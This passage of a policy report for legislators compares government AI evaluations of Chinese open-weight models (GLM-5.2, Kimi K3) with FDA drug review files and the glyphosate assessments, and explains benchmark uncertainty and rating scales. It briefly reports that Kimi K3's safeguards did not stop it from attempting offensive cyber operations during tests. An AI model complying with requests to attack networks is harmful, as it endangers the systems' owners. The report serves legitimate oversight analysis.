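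The same arithmetic shows why it was right to say only that GLM-5.2 "probably" led the open-weight models in coding. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 43.8 ± 5.4 on PortBench, 2.1 points higher than GLM-5.2. The standard error of that difference is 7.0 points, so the result doesn't show which model is better. CAISI had defined "coding" to include cyber tasks, and GLM-5.2 scored higher on one cyber test, but CAISI had estimated DeepSeek's score on that test from a subset of the tasks.

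The choice of test matters at least as much as the ±. In mathematics, GLM-5.2 matched or slightly beat Opus 4.8, scoring 98.6 against 97.1 on one set of problems. A company that published only its mathematics scores could honestly report a tie. NIST argues in separate guidance that evaluations are more valid when evaluators state the statistical model behind their analysis. By that standard, CAISI should at least have defined the ± in its table.

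### What 400 points means

CAISI also combined many test results into a single scale, on which an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. Few legislators will find this intuitive, but staff can convert it into ordinary probabilities.

The method comes from school examinations, where examiners estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance *p* that the model solves the task is

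*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The odds of success, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), are then e^(θ − δ). Raising θ by about 2.3 multiplies the odds by ten on every task, and CAISI counts that increase as 400 points. A lead of *D* points therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(*D*/400). Chess ratings use the same conversion.

What a lead means in practice depends on how hard the task is:

| Weaker model's chance of solving a task | Chance for a model 100 points higher | 200 points higher | 400 points higher |
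|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 9% |
| 10% | 16% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 64% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 94% | 97% | 99% |

"Ten times the odds" therefore does not mean ten times as likely. On an easy task, 400 points makes hardly any difference, because the weaker model nearly always succeeds anyway. On a task that the weaker model solves one time in ten, the stronger model succeeds about half the time. A committee should care about the second case if the task is breaking into a computer.

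The scale can also correct a misleading impression from raw scores. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench but by only 12 on SWE-Bench Verified, where the scores were 75.3 and 87.1. On both tests, the two models' odds of solving a task differ by a factor of about 2.2, or roughly 135 points on CAISI's scale. This is approximate because a test score averages over easy and hard tasks, but it suggests that GLM-5.2 was about as far behind Opus 4.8 on the public test as on the private one.

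A single number for ability is also accurate only if a model that is better at one kind of task is better at all of them by the same factor, and GLM-5.2's results in mathematics and coding show that this is untrue. CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks, which is more useful to anyone worried about hacking.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave independent support for the cyber result. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the American model Opus 4.6, as CAISI had found. On longer simulated attacks it matched only the older Opus 4.5, but AISI treated this as weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests. AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It said it had probably underestimated the open-weight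 models slightly, because it had not tried to get the best possible performance out of them.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

On 16 July, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. A week later, before Moonshot had made the model available to download, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

They used two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, part of the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The figure for the American models on ExploitBench comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

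| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is that the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models had done so in six or seven out of ten.

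UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the single success that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access and told it to attack. They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests.

The institutes stated several limits. They called the results preliminary and had run only a few tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, and a route deliberately included for the attacker. The institutes had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, as CAISI had done in its GLM-5.2 tests.

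Small numbers of tests add further uncertainty. If a model succeeds on 0 of 41 tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 7 percent. One success in ten attempts could mean a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best American models, but these results don't show how often it would complete such an attack.

GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench also changed, from 21.4 ± 0.9 in CAISI's earlier report to 24 percent in the joint one, which does not explain the difference. A standard error covers only chance variation within one setup, not changes in software, time limits or scoring, so legislators should be wary of comparing scores across reports, even from the same agency.

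The Kimi K3 assessment is a weaker check on a company's claims than the GLM-5.2 report. The institutes did not print any of Moonshot's claims, and Shen noted that they did not name the leading American models. A committee member could learn from the assessment that Kimi K3 trailed those models, but not whether Moonshot had exaggerated or which American company had the most capable model for attacks.

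### Two readings of one assessment

People soon brought the Kimi K3 assessment into political arguments. On 17 July, before the assessment came out, White House technology adviser David Sacks had called the model's success "concerning" because it had topped a public coding ranking. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he used this to argue that America needed light regulation to stay ahead of China.

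About a week later, Sacks said that the panic over Kimi should stop. *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports a post in which he cited the new assessment as evidence that American models were still ahead and said that the president's light regulation was working. He was supporting Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had also cited the assessment. Sacks recommended the same policy when the Chinese model looked strong and when it looked weak, so the test result cannot have had much effect on his recommendation.

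Lutnick had drawn a similar conclusion from an earlier CAISI report. In October 2025, Tom's Hardware reported, he wrote that "DeepSeek lags far behind, especially in cyber and software engineering" and gave this as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. CAISI is part of his department, so the politician responsible for the tests is also one of the first people to interpret them for the public.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), read the Kimi K3 assessment differently. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he quoted the finding that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. He asked how the department would prevent incidents involving future Chinese models and why CAISI had no permanent director. He also asked about reports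 that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments.

Both sides quoted the assessment accurately. A model can be much less capable than its rivals and still comply with requests to help with an attack. Khanna did not mention that Kimi K3 had failed to achieve the most serious outcome on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, and Sacks's post, as InternetUA reported it, did not mention the safeguards. The institutes had put both findings in the opening summary, so anyone who checked either claim against the original would have found the omitted finding within a few lines.

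Neither finding shows that American safeguards would have worked better, because the institutes had turned some of them off. CAISI had made that comparison for GLM-5.2 in separate tests, with the American models' public safeguards on. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. A committee comparing safeguards should use those results.

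### Why unnamed results cannot check a company's claim

UK AISI's best-known publication, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), takes another approach. It draws on two years of the institute's research, and AISI said the aim was to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

AISI reported that an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the protections of "Model A" against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for "Model B", which was released six months later. It also found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

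Members can use these findings to check claims about the industry as a whole. If a trade association told a committee that AI safeguards were now reliable, a member could cite AISI's report in reply. But if Larkfield told the committee that its own safeguards take days to defeat, members could not use the report to check that claim, because they cannot tell whether Larkfield made Model A, Model B or neither.

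There are reasonable arguments for leaving names out. Naming the weaker model could direct attackers to it, and AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access. The security argument weakens once a developer has fixed the fault or withdrawn the model. The concern about access remains even then, and leaving names out for that reason protects the company with the worst result as much as any other.

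AISI does name American models elsewhere, and its publications covered only American systems until 2026, according to Just Security. In spring 2026 it published an evaluation that placed GPT-5.5 among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It had reached a similar view of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Legislators can learn from such findings that a product is powerful, which its developer is usually happy to confirm, but not whether the developer has overstated its safety.

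The models CAISI has named in its published assessments are mostly Chinese. NIST's list includes reports on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models since 2025, and continues after the center became CAISSI in autumn 2026. One reason is that the administration, in its AI Action Plan, told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and party propaganda. Another is that CAISI is limited in what it can write about models that developers lend it.

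Public reports in which either institute contradicts a named American developer are therefore very scarce. CAISI printed Z.ai's claim and then said that the government's measurement differed, but no prominent report does the same with an American company's claim. The side-by-side format has worked for a foreign company whose model the agency could download. Nobody yet knows whether an institute would use it for a company whose cooperation it needs, or whether ministers would allow that.

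The one-sided record could give Congress the impression that only Chinese companies exaggerate, though it doesn't make the GLM-5.2 findings wrong. Government tests sometimes support Chinese developers' claims, too. According to KrASIA, Z.ai said that its next model, GLM-5.3, scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 percent. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that in October, Japan's AI Safety Institute also found the new model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. Lawmakers have more reason to trust an agency's findings, whether they support or contradict a company, if it publishes both kinds as readily.

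CAISI already has much of what it would need to treat American companies in the same way. Its GLM-5.2 report includes scores for Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same tests and with the same measure of uncertainty, but only for comparison with the Chinese model. CAISI could add Anthropic's and OpenAI's own claims about these models without any new testing. It acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its setup, so it would have to explain any differences carefully.

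## Drug review files that show who holds which view

CAISI chose to print Z.ai's claims beside its own findings, and it is not required to do the same for the next model. By contrast, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new kind of medicine, it must publish the papers its reviewers wrote, including passages in which they disagree with the sponsor or with each other. These papers are not testimony, so they do not go through OMB. Committee staff can download them and quote a named government scientist without inviting anyone to a hearing.

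### How a review produces its papers

A sponsor that wants to sell a new drug sends FDA an application containing its trial data. Medical reviewers judge whether patients benefited and what harm they suffered, while statisticians check the sponsor's calculations. Other specialists study how the body processes the drug, what it did to animals and how the sponsor makes it. Traditionally, each discipline wrote its own review. Senior staff then combined the reviewers' conclusions in a summary review, and the director responsible for the decision wrote a memo agreeing with the summary or explaining why they disagreed.

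Before approving a drug with a new active ingredient, FDA must also consult an advisory committee of outside experts or explain why it did not. Members read a briefing document, hear from FDA and the sponsor in public, and vote on FDA's questions. FDA staff cannot vote, and the agency does not have to follow the committee's vote.

| Paper | Whose view it gives | When outsiders can read it |
|---|---|---|
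| Discipline review | One reviewer or discipline | Within 30 days after approval, if the discipline wrote one |
| Summary review | The review team, including its disagreements | Within 48 hours after approval |
| Decision memo | The director who decides | Within 30 days after approval |
| Briefing document | FDA and the sponsor, usually in separate documents | Usually two business days before the committee meets |
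| Committee vote | Outside experts | On the day of the meeting |
| Rejection letter | FDA as an institution | Since September 2025, soon after FDA sends it |

### What the 2007 law requires

Congress required FDA to publish its drug review files in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, after several drug-safety failures, including one involving the painkiller Vioxx. The rule was section 916 of the act and is now section 355(l) of title 21 of the U.S. Code. The summary review must give the conclusions of every discipline and note "disagreements with the applicant and within the review team and how they were resolved". The file also includes the directors' decision and FDA's other documents on the application. Once a scientific review is final, neither managers nor the reviewer may alter it.

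It is worth reading the law itself. In a summary for members of Congress, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)*, the analysts mentioned disagreements with the applicant but left out those within the review team. They also described the 30-day deadline as if it covered every approval. The text has several limits:

- FDA has to publish the file only if it approves the drug.
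- Publication comes after the decision, so nobody outside can use the file to influence it.
- The 30-day deadline applies automatically only to drugs with a new active ingredient. For other drugs, it starts after the third freedom of information request.
- The file identifies only those staff who took part in the decision and agree to be named.
- FDA can remove trade secrets and confidential commercial information.
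- The ban on alterations protects only finished reviews, so a manager can still press a reviewer to change a draft.

### Recorded disagreements are fairly common

*Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the files for all 174 new drugs that FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. It found at least one disagreement in 42 of them, or 24 percent. In 12 files, staff disagreed about whether to approve the drug. More often they disagreed about the conditions of approval, such as safety warnings or further studies.

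Most of these disputes were between disciplines or between a discipline and senior staff, so reporting only a single agency view would have hidden them. The sample contains only drugs that FDA approved, so it excludes reviewers who wanted to approve a drug that the agency rejected. It also excludes anyone who disagreed only in conversation.

A legislator who sees a recorded disagreement cannot assume that the drug is dangerous. Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues (2023), in *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions*, studied the same 174 drugs and found that FDA later took safety action, such as adding a warning, on 38 percent of those that reviewers had disagreed about and on 62 percent of the others. The disputed drugs were more likely to carry FDA's strongest warning from the start (48 percent against 31 percent). Eadie and colleagues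 suggest that disagreement may lead the agency to deal with risks early. This is plausible, but the two groups of drugs may have differed in other ways, such as how many people took them.

### One joint review instead of several

In June 2019 FDA announced that it was replacing separate discipline reviews with an integrated review, which the whole team writes together. FDA's working groups had found the old files were repetitive and gave too little attention to the key issues, according to *Evaluating integration in collaborative cross-disciplinary FDA new drug reviews*.

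The new document opens with an executive summary that describes differences of scientific opinion. The joint assessment that follows includes any dissenting interpretations of the data. Reviewers who disagree with significant parts of these sections, or with the final decision, write separate reviews for the appendices (FDA, *New Drugs Regulatory Program Modernization*, 2024).

*Integrated Drug Reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration* (Herder, Morten and Doshi, 2020) argued that this exposed a loophole in the 2007 law. FDA must publish the documents it generates, but if nobody writes a separate review, there is none to publish. For example, in October 2019 the consumer group Public Citizen requested the individual reviews behind the joint review of the drug Balversa, and it sued when FDA did not respond. FDA then told the group that it had no such records, and the group dropped the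 case.

FDA staff wrote a letter denying that the new format was a way around the law. Doshi, Morten and Herder (2020) answered it in *Integrated Drug Reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration—Reply*. The staff have a reasonable case on serious disputes, since the format provides for dissent in all three of its parts.

Disputes that the team settles before the decision are harder to see. Livornese (2024), a lawyer who uses these files to predict how FDA will treat similar products, complained in *CDER Wants YOU to Tell It How to Improve the Integrated Review* that the files leave out resolved differences and the calculations needed to check a result. FDA's drug centre also distinguishes agreement from "alignment", which means that staff support a decision after managers have considered their views. A reviewer can align with a decision they think is wrong, and may then have no reason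 to write a separate review.

The integrated review is probably better for a committee member who has only half an hour, but it shows less clearly who believed what. If someone repeated MacGregor and colleagues' count on integrated reviews, they could find fewer disagreements even if reviewers disagreed just as often.

### Aducanumab and the shared briefing document

Biogen developed aducanumab, an antibody that removes the protein amyloid from the brain, to treat Alzheimer's disease. It ran two large trials of the same design in people with early disease. In March 2019 it stopped both because an interim analysis predicted they would fail.

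Fuller data then gave conflicting results. In Study 302, known as EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 22 percent less over 18 months than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. In Study 301, known as ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined about 2 percent more than those on placebo. Biogen argued that ENGAGE had failed largely because too few of its patients received the full high dose for long enough.

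FDA and the sponsor normally write separate briefing documents, but for the advisory committee meeting on 6 November 2020 they shared one, with sections for each. FDA wanted members to avoid reading two descriptions of the same trials and to concentrate on the points in dispute.

In the FDA's sections of the document, clinical staff described EMERGE as highly persuasive. The document also included a review by FDA statistician Tristan Massie, who disagreed. He thought that one trial contradicted the other, that the evidence did not show that the drug slowed the disease, and that Biogen should run another trial.

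FDA released the document two days before the meeting. Biogen's shares rose 44 percent, according to Citeline's *Outlook For Biogen's Aducanumab Brightens Based On FDA Clues*, even though Massie's objections were public. Investors were trying to predict what FDA would do, and they got it right. A legislator who read the document the same way would have learned which way the agency was leaning but could easily have missed how weak one of its own experts thought the evidence was.

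The committee took Massie's side of the argument:

| Question to the committee | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, considered without regard to ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
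| Given all the evidence, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The wording of the first question favoured the drug because members had to set aside ENGAGE, the trial that failed. FDA's own *Draft Questions* (2020) described that trial as "a negative study". Eight of the eleven members still voted no. Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* reported that nobody voted yes on the last question.

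*Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020) reported that some members also found it hard to separate FDA's perspective from Biogen's in the shared document. BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer's candidate* (2020) reported that members accused the agency of bias in how it presented the analyses. The following month, Public Citizen (2020) wrote to FDA and the health department's inspector general, arguing that close collaboration with Biogen had compromised the independence of senior staff and reviewers.

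FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 through accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market because of its effect on a biological marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Here the marker was amyloid. In a memo that day, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, Dunn (2021) thanked the committee for its "candid discussion and feedback". But FDA had never asked members whether lowering amyloid was a good enough reason to approve the drug. Three of them resigned in protest.

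Later that month, FDA published papers from the approval file. They showed that the head of the agency's statistics office, like Massie, had found the evidence insufficient for any kind of approval. The public learned this only after the decision.

### What a reader could tell from the shared document

In November 2020, a careful reader of the shared document could see both trial results, Biogen's explanation of why they conflicted, and a named FDA scientist's reasons for rejecting that explanation. The document therefore did not suppress the dissent, and the committee largely agreed with it.

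Readers of the joint document could not tell how widely FDA staff shared Massie's view, or how much Biogen had influenced the sections under FDA's name. In December 2022, staff of two House committees published their investigation, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*. They found that FDA and Biogen had worked on the joint document together for months, which let the company see the agency's responses early. One paragraph drafted by FDA staff ended up in Biogen's section. The investigators concluded that the joint document did not adequately represent the differing views within FDA.

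They also counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between FDA and Biogen over 12 months, and found that the agency had not kept proper records of all its contacts. They recommended that it do so and adopt a protocol for shared briefing documents. Sponsors and regulators have good reasons to talk during a review, particularly when a trial's results are confusing, but outsiders could not see how those conversations had shaped the text.

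Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling aducanumab. Sales had been very low, and the company said its decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence that Massie was right about the drug, although his description of the two trials was accurate.

FDA does not often depart from its advisers in this way. From 2010 to 2021, its decisions differed from 25 of 207 committee votes on initial approvals, or 12 percent, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. In 20 of those cases FDA approved a drug after a negative vote, and in the other five it never approved a drug the committee had supported. Herder, in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, studied other accelerated approvals and interviewed senior FDA officials. He warned against designing reforms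 around aducanumab alone and called for structural changes to the agency's priorities.

### What companies left out of FDA's rejection letters

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. Until 2025 these letters were usually confidential, so the public relied on whatever the company chose to announce.

A team of FDA staff could read both the agency's letters and the companies' press releases. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015) covers all 61 applications for which FDA's drug centre first issued a letter declining approval between August 2008 and June 2013. Of these, 48 were for conventional drugs and 13 for biological products, according to *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015). The team divided each letter and press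 release into separate statements, sorted them by subject and checked which ones matched.

| What FDA told the sponsor | Number in the letters | Number matched in press releases |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug works | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters asking for a new trial of safety or effectiveness | 32 | 19 (59%) |
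| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 |

Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and another 13 press releases matched nothing FDA had written. In those 24 cases, 39 percent of the total, company press releases gave the public none of FDA's reasons. Doshi (2015) pointed out in *The many problems of the research enterprise* that no company published the letter itself.

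The 14 percent figure gives every statement equal weight, so a small manufacturing defect counts as much as a failed trial. A short press release could cover the most important reason and still score badly. Companies did report the need for a new trial much more often than other points, but they mentioned higher death rates in only one case out of seven, so they also left out serious points. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that when FDA refused to begin reviewing an application, companies disclosed just 5 percent of its reasons.

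These studies show companies leaving out information rather than lying. Lurie described the press releases as typically accurate but incomplete, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2015). Omissions can mislead a legislator in much the same way as lies. For example, Larkfield could truthfully tell a committee that an institute had "asked for further tests of the marking software" while leaving out the 30 harmful answers.

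### How FDA publishes the letters now

When FDA published about 200 rejection letters in July 2025, it said that sponsors "often misrepresent the rationale behind FDA's decision", according to *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters* from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. That accusation is stronger than the 2015 findings support. In those findings, companies had left out 85 percent of FDA's statements about safety and effectiveness concerns, but RAPS reported that 85 percent of companies had failed to mention such concerns.

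Public Citizen's drug newsletter, *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, noted that on 4 September 2025 FDA posted 89 more letters and announced that it would release new ones in real time. Under this policy, FDA sends each letter to the sponsor and publishes it soon afterwards, with trade secrets and confidential commercial information removed. A committee member can then check the company's announcement against FDA's letter, much as CAISI did with Z.ai's claims.

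The 2007 law does not cover these letters, so a future commissioner could probably stop publishing them. Scott Gottlieb, a previous commissioner, changed course on publishing them in 2018. The consumer group CSPI, which Lurie now heads, welcomed the release in *FDA releases denial letters for unapproved drugs, a step toward transparency* and urged the agency to stay committed to it.

A rejection letter also gives only the agency's position. A reader can see that FDA disagreed with the sponsor but not whether its medical reviewer disagreed with its statistician, because FDA does not have to publish the internal reviews of a rejected drug.

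### What the format needs in order to work

Lawmakers can judge a dissent more easily if they know who wrote it. Massie's review gave his name and discipline, so committee members and later investigators knew whose analysis to examine. Some staff will have good reason to remain anonymous, and the 2007 law lets them. If they do, the file should at least state their discipline and role.

Each side also needs to write its own section and finish it before seeing the other's draft. The aducanumab document had separate sections, but the two sides passed drafts back and forth. FDA and a sponsor could still save work by jointly describing how the trials were run, as long as they wrote their interpretations separately.

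Someone with authority then has to answer the dissent. Under *Equal Voice* (2025), the FDA drug centre's policy on this, a reviewer who formally appeals a decision writes a signed and dated statement, which nobody may change or remove from the file. The deciding official must write a memo explaining the decision and how they considered any differences of opinion. FDA must also respond to an advisory committee within 90 days, with a decision or its reasons for not having reached one. Neither rule requires a reply to each point, so an official can acknowledge a dissent without addressing its main argument. In the aducanumab case, the main argument was that a positive trial should not outweigh a negative one of the same design.

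The file is most useful if FDA publishes it before the decision, but the 2007 law does not require that. Briefing documents come out beforehand, but they leave readers only two days to get through hundreds of pages. Earlier release would have drawbacks, since reviewers may still change their minds and a single document can move a company's share price sharply. FDA could limit the first problem by publishing only finished reviews.

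AISI and CAISI do not approve models, so they would have to publish a file on Larkfield's model before the company launched it. The file would have to name the staff who re-marked the answers and print the company's explanation of its count in a separate section. Unlike a drug company, which needs FDA's approval, Larkfield could refuse to lend its model on those terms.

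## Environmental assessments that show who produced each study

The FDA reviewers who disagreed about aducanumab had read the same trials, but two public bodies assessing the same pesticide may read different studies. A legislator who sees only their conclusions cannot tell whether they disagree about the science or looked at different parts of it. Glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, is probably the best-documented case.

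In March 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In 2016 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which decides whether companies can sell pesticides, found it "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" at the doses it considered relevant. European regulators also found no significant cancer risk to the public.

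### Can it cause cancer, and how likely is that?

IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer under some circumstances. EPA and most other regulators assess risk, meaning how much cancer to expect at the levels people are exposed to. IARC identifies hazards "even when risks are very low at current exposure levels", according to a passage that Bayer, which now owns Roundup, quotes on its website. For example, IARC puts both processed meat and tobacco in its highest category, although smoking causes far more cancer.

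Kabat (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, objected that IARC counts any evidence of possible carcinogenicity, however irrelevant to real exposure. This is a good reason not to read "probably carcinogenic" as a forecast. But an estimate of risk also depends on whose exposure the agency considers. Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, wrote that EPA concentrated on residues in food. A farm worker with a leaking backpack sprayer can get far more glyphosate on the skin in an afternoon. A committee setting limits for food needs the kind of estimate EPA made, but one writing safety rules for farm workers needs an estimate of risk at their exposures, which neither agency's report gave.

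### Counting the tests

Both bodies looked at tumours in laboratory animals, cancer in people who had used glyphosate, and genotoxicity, which is damage to genes or chromosomes that can lead to cancer. Benbrook took the genotoxicity tests they cited and sorted them by producer and result. Sponsors, which American pesticide law calls registrants, had produced some of the tests, and most of these were unpublished. The others had appeared in the scientific literature.

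| Substance tested | Sponsors' tests: positive | Published tests: positive |
|---|---|---|
| Pure glyphosate | 1 of 52 (2%) | 35 of 52 (67%) |
| Weedkillers containing glyphosate | 0 of 43 (0%) | 49 of 65 (75%) |
| AMPA, which glyphosate breaks down into | None | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| **All** | **1 of 95 (1%)** | **89 of 122 (73%)** |

EPA cited many of the sponsors' tests, and IARC's main tables contain none of them. Benbrook's figures for the overlap between the two bodies make it possible to work out how much this mattered:

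| Cited by | Tests | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 51 | 28 (55%) |
| EPA only | 109 | 7 (6%) |
| IARC only | 67 | 55 (82%) |
| **EPA in total** | **160** | **35 (22%)** |
| **IARC in total** | **118** | **83 (70%)** |

The sponsors' tests account for 30 of the 48 percentage points between the two totals. Without those 95 tests, EPA would have had 34 positive results out of 65, or 52 percent. The other 18 points come from the published tests that only one of the two bodies cited. Of the 67 that only IARC cited, 53 were on fish, amphibians and other non-mammals. Regulators usually give such tests less weight when judging effects on people.

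These figures are approximate, because the two bodies classified some tests differently and Benbrook's totals vary by about ten between tables. Benbrook's text also describes all 109 EPA-only tests as sponsors' studies, but the correct number is probably 95, which fits the 87 percent given in Texas Organic Research Center's *Glyphosate*.

### Why did sponsors' tests come out differently?

Sponsors and published researchers got different results partly because they ran different tests. Of the sponsors' 95 tests, 51 looked for mutations in bacteria, although EPA requires only one such test for an active ingredient. Glyphosate rarely tests positive in bacteria, whoever runs the test. Published researchers ran only seven of these tests and preferred direct measures of DNA damage, which are usually positive for glyphosate.

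To allow for this, we can ask how many of the sponsors' 95 tests would have been positive if each type had come out positive as often as it did in the published literature. That gives about 7 of the 51 bacterial tests, 14.5 of the 29 micronucleus tests in live mammals (which look for stray pieces of chromosome) and 11 of the remaining 15:

(7.3 + 14.5 + 10.9) ÷ 95 ≈ 34 percent.

So the choice of tests explains the difference between 73 and 34 percent, more than half of the gap between published and sponsored results. It doesn't explain why the sponsors' rate was 1 percent rather than 34. In the micronucleus tests, sponsors got 1 positive result out of 29, while published researchers got 10 out of 20.

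The remaining difference could have several causes. Sponsors' reports sometimes record a response but classify the test as negative because the dose was excessive or the cells were dying for another reason. Academic researchers may not publish negative results. Benbrook points out that about 27 percent of the published tests were negative, but nobody knows how many went unreported on either side. Companies also publish studies, so not all published tests are independent.

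Benbrook has an interest of his own, because he has been a paid expert witness since September 2016 for people suing over Roundup and cancer. He disclosed this work in the paper and said that the lawyers had no part in writing it. His counts are fairly safe to use because anyone can check them against his supplementary tables, which list every test. His suggestion that companies may have run cheap bacterial tests to increase the number of negative results calls for more caution, because it is an inference about motive.

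### Two readings of the same animals

Different evidence explains only part of the dispute. Benbrook thought that IARC would probably not have chosen "probably carcinogenic" if it had limited itself to the exposures that EPA considered. Participants in an expert workshop disagreed, according to *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*. They thought the main cause was how each body interpreted the animal studies, rather than the distinction between hazard and risk or between pure glyphosate and finished weedkillers.

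Their example concerns two statistical tests. A trend test asks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. A pairwise test compares one dosed group with the undosed animals. Suppose a laboratory gives four groups of 50 rats no glyphosate, a low dose, a medium dose and a high dose, and finds tumours in 0, 1, 2 and 4 rats respectively. If glyphosate had no effect, a rising trend at least this strong would appear by chance 1 to 2 percent of the time, and a difference of 4 to 0 between the high-dose and undosed groups would appear about 6 percent of the time. At the usual 5 percent threshold, the trend test is positive and the pairwise test is negative.

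Under EPA's guidelines, a significant result in either the trend test or the pairwise test is enough to rule out chance. But the workshop found that EPA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had set aside some positive trends partly because the pairwise tests were negative. Requiring both tests to be significant makes it easier to miss a real effect.

Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017), in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, defended the EU assessment on the grounds that the tumours appeared inconsistently between sexes and studies, and at very high doses. EU assessors had also read the companies' full reports, while IARC had only official summaries of them. Both had the same studies of people, but IARC called that evidence "limited" and the EU said it was too contradictory even for that label. A table of who funded each study would not have settled this disagreement,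 but it would have shown a legislator that funding was not the cause.

### The copied German text

In the EU, one member state usually writes the first draft of a pesticide assessment. Germany wrote the draft for glyphosate's renewal, and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) covered human health. The applicants, a group of companies called the Glyphosate Task Force, supplied summaries of their own studies and of published studies. The BfR concluded that glyphosate was not carcinogenic.

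In 2015 *The Guardian* suggested that the companies had written much of the BfR's draft. Germany's agriculture ministry denied this in a written answer to Green members of parliament, saying the report "contained only assessments written by BfR staff". The accusation resurfaced in 2017, and nine members of the European Parliament later commissioned an analysis, *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste* (Weber and Burtscher-Schaden, 2019).

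They used software to find passages that appeared in both the German assessment and the companies' application. Then they examined each match and, following the BfR's own definition, classed it as plagiarism if the agency had presented the text as its own.

| Part of the assessment | Copied text | Text classed as plagiarism |
|---|---|---|
| Health: published studies (BfR) | 72.8% | 50.1% |
| Health: companies' studies (BfR) | 81.4% | None |
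| Environment: published studies (German Environment Agency) | 2.5% | 0.1% |

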